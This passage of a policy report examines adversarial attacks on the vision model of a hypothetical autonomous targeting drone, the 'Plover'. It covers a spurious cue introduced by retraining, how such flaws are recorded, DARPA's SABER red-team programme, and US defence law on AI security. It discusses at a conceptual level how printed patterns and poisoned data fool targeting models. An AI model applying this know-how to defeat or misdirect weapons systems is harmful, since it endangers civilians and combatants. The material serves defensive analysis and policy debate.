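The overall error rate has fallen by more than half, but the model is now 12 times as likely to mistake a lorry for a target if its cover carries printing, such as an advertisement. Bold printing appeared only on radar vehicles in the training data, so the model began to treat it as a sign of one. If a Plover passes 50 such lorries on a flight, it will now mistake six of them for targets on average, up from 0.5.

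A smaller test could easily have missed this. With only ten pictures of lorries with printed covers, the chance of seeing no errors in the new version would have been 0.88¹⁰, or about 28%. The manufacturer should add correctly labelled pictures of these lorries to the training data and test again. The change might also need a new senior review.

Wang and colleagues ran into a similar problem. Training on pictures with blacked-out backgrounds raised average confidence under the strongest standard attack from 0.25 to 0.59. But the model began to detect cars where there were none, and its average precision on ordinary pictures fell from 1.00 to 0.64. Another round of training with the original pictures mixed in restored precision to 1.00 and kept the protection.

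### Recording flaws in models

Public vulnerability catalogues suit ordinary software better than machine-learning models. A CVE entry identifies a flaw in particular versions of a product. This works when the flaw is in the code around a model, such as a loading program that lets a malicious model file run commands, but works badly for a weakness that nearly all models share. In 2020 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University issued a vulnerability note that covered most of modern machine learning, because it applied to classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard training method. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of flaw, includes poor handling of manipulated inputs, but an army can't tell from the type of flaw which of its aircraft are at risk.

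The Plover's owners therefore need their own records. An entry could identify the model file by its hash and list the training data, the conditions of the failure and how often it occurs. "Version 7 misses 65% of radar vehicles with this cover in daylight" is more useful than "vulnerable". The record should also name the public model the manufacturer started from, because a retrained model can inherit its weaknesses. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, a pattern designed against the public model reduced the retrained model's confidence from 0.96 to 0.36.

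Congress may require something similar. The House Armed Services Committee's draft provisions for the fiscal 2027 defence bill include a Department of Defense programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

### SABER and tests under battlefield conditions

Very little is known publicly about how these attacks work against military equipment. DARPA's *SABER* (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) page says that researchers have typically tested them in much more controlled conditions than a battlefield would allow, and that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". The programme is meant to build a red team that attacks autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises. It targets systems, including some that are not weapons, that could enter service within one to three years.

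DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced SABER, a 24-month programme with four stages. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said that researchers had not fully explored how an enemy could combine different attacks. An applicant asked whether defeating one sensor would be enough on a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, or on a drone with colour and thermal cameras. DARPA replied in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the red team would have to consider effects on multiple sensors. This makes SABER a harder and more relevant test than putting a printed pattern in front of a single camera.

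SABER does not appear to have published any results yet. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract for the programme only in May 2026, so some of the work will probably continue into 2028. Even then, DARPA may keep the most useful findings secret, since they would show an enemy which attacks work.

### Legal requirements in the United States

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, covers the security of military AI in general, not just weapons. Section 1512 gave the Department of Defense 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to write a cybersecurity policy for AI and machine learning, and required a report by 31 August, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* explains that the policy has to cover a system's whole life, staff training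 and threats specific to AI. Legis1 lists poisoned data, counterfeit parts and unauthorised access among the risks the policy must address.

Section 1513 orders a framework for the cyber and physical security of AI that the department buys, and Lawfare notes that the resulting standards will become requirements in all relevant contracts. For the Plover, this could oblige the manufacturer to protect its training pictures and weights as carefully as its source code. ARI lobbied for the section, and its *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* predicts that it will give suppliers a reason to guard against model theft and poisoned data from the start. The army's protection will depend on the standards, because the department must also weigh costs against benefits, as AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) points out. Even if a contract requires the supplier to secure its model file, that will not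 protect against a pattern placed on a roof to fool the model.

### Whether the risk is acceptable

Critics can argue that these flaws make autonomous targeting unfit for any place where an enemy is trying to deceive the weapon. Error rates measured in tests are reliable forecasts only if the battlefield resembles the tests, and the enemy will try to make it different. Nobody can prove that a model has no other weakness, and a pattern that fools one Plover will probably fool all 400. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* reports a related warning from AI and safety engineers that putting commercial AI into military systems gives adversaries more vulnerabilities to exploit.

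Supporters reply that no sensor or soldier is immune to deception, and that using several sensors, narrow tasks and frequent retraining can keep the risk low enough. They can cite RACER, DARPA's programme for self-driving off-road vehicles. *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that earlier vehicles often needed weeks of retraining and that RACER's software was designed to adapt faster. The vehicle also adjusts its speed and path when its surroundings look unusual. The equivalent for a Plover would be to hold fire. But this works only if the model detects that something is unusual, and a well-designed pattern can cause it to give a wrong answer with high confidence.

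Frequent retraining helps only if the army can retrain faster than the enemy changes its patterns. If the enemy introduces a new pattern every 30 days and the army needs 20 days to notice it, retrain the model and test the result, the fleet is vulnerable two-thirds of the time. Cutting the delay to five days would reduce that to one-sixth, but hurried tests are more likely to miss a new error like the one with the printed covers.

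The supporters' case is strongest where the model's mistakes lead to missed targets instead of wrongful attacks. Suppose the Plover also carried a receiver for radar signals, operated in an area with few civilian vehicles, and attacked only when the receiver and the camera detected the same target. An enemy could often hide from it by switching off a radar or printing a pattern, which would waste flights without killing anyone. The critics are right about a weapon that must pick out fighters among civilians in a city, where a second sensor adds little and one false match can kill someone. No public test comes close to showing that a model could make that distinction reliably against an enemy trying to make it fail.
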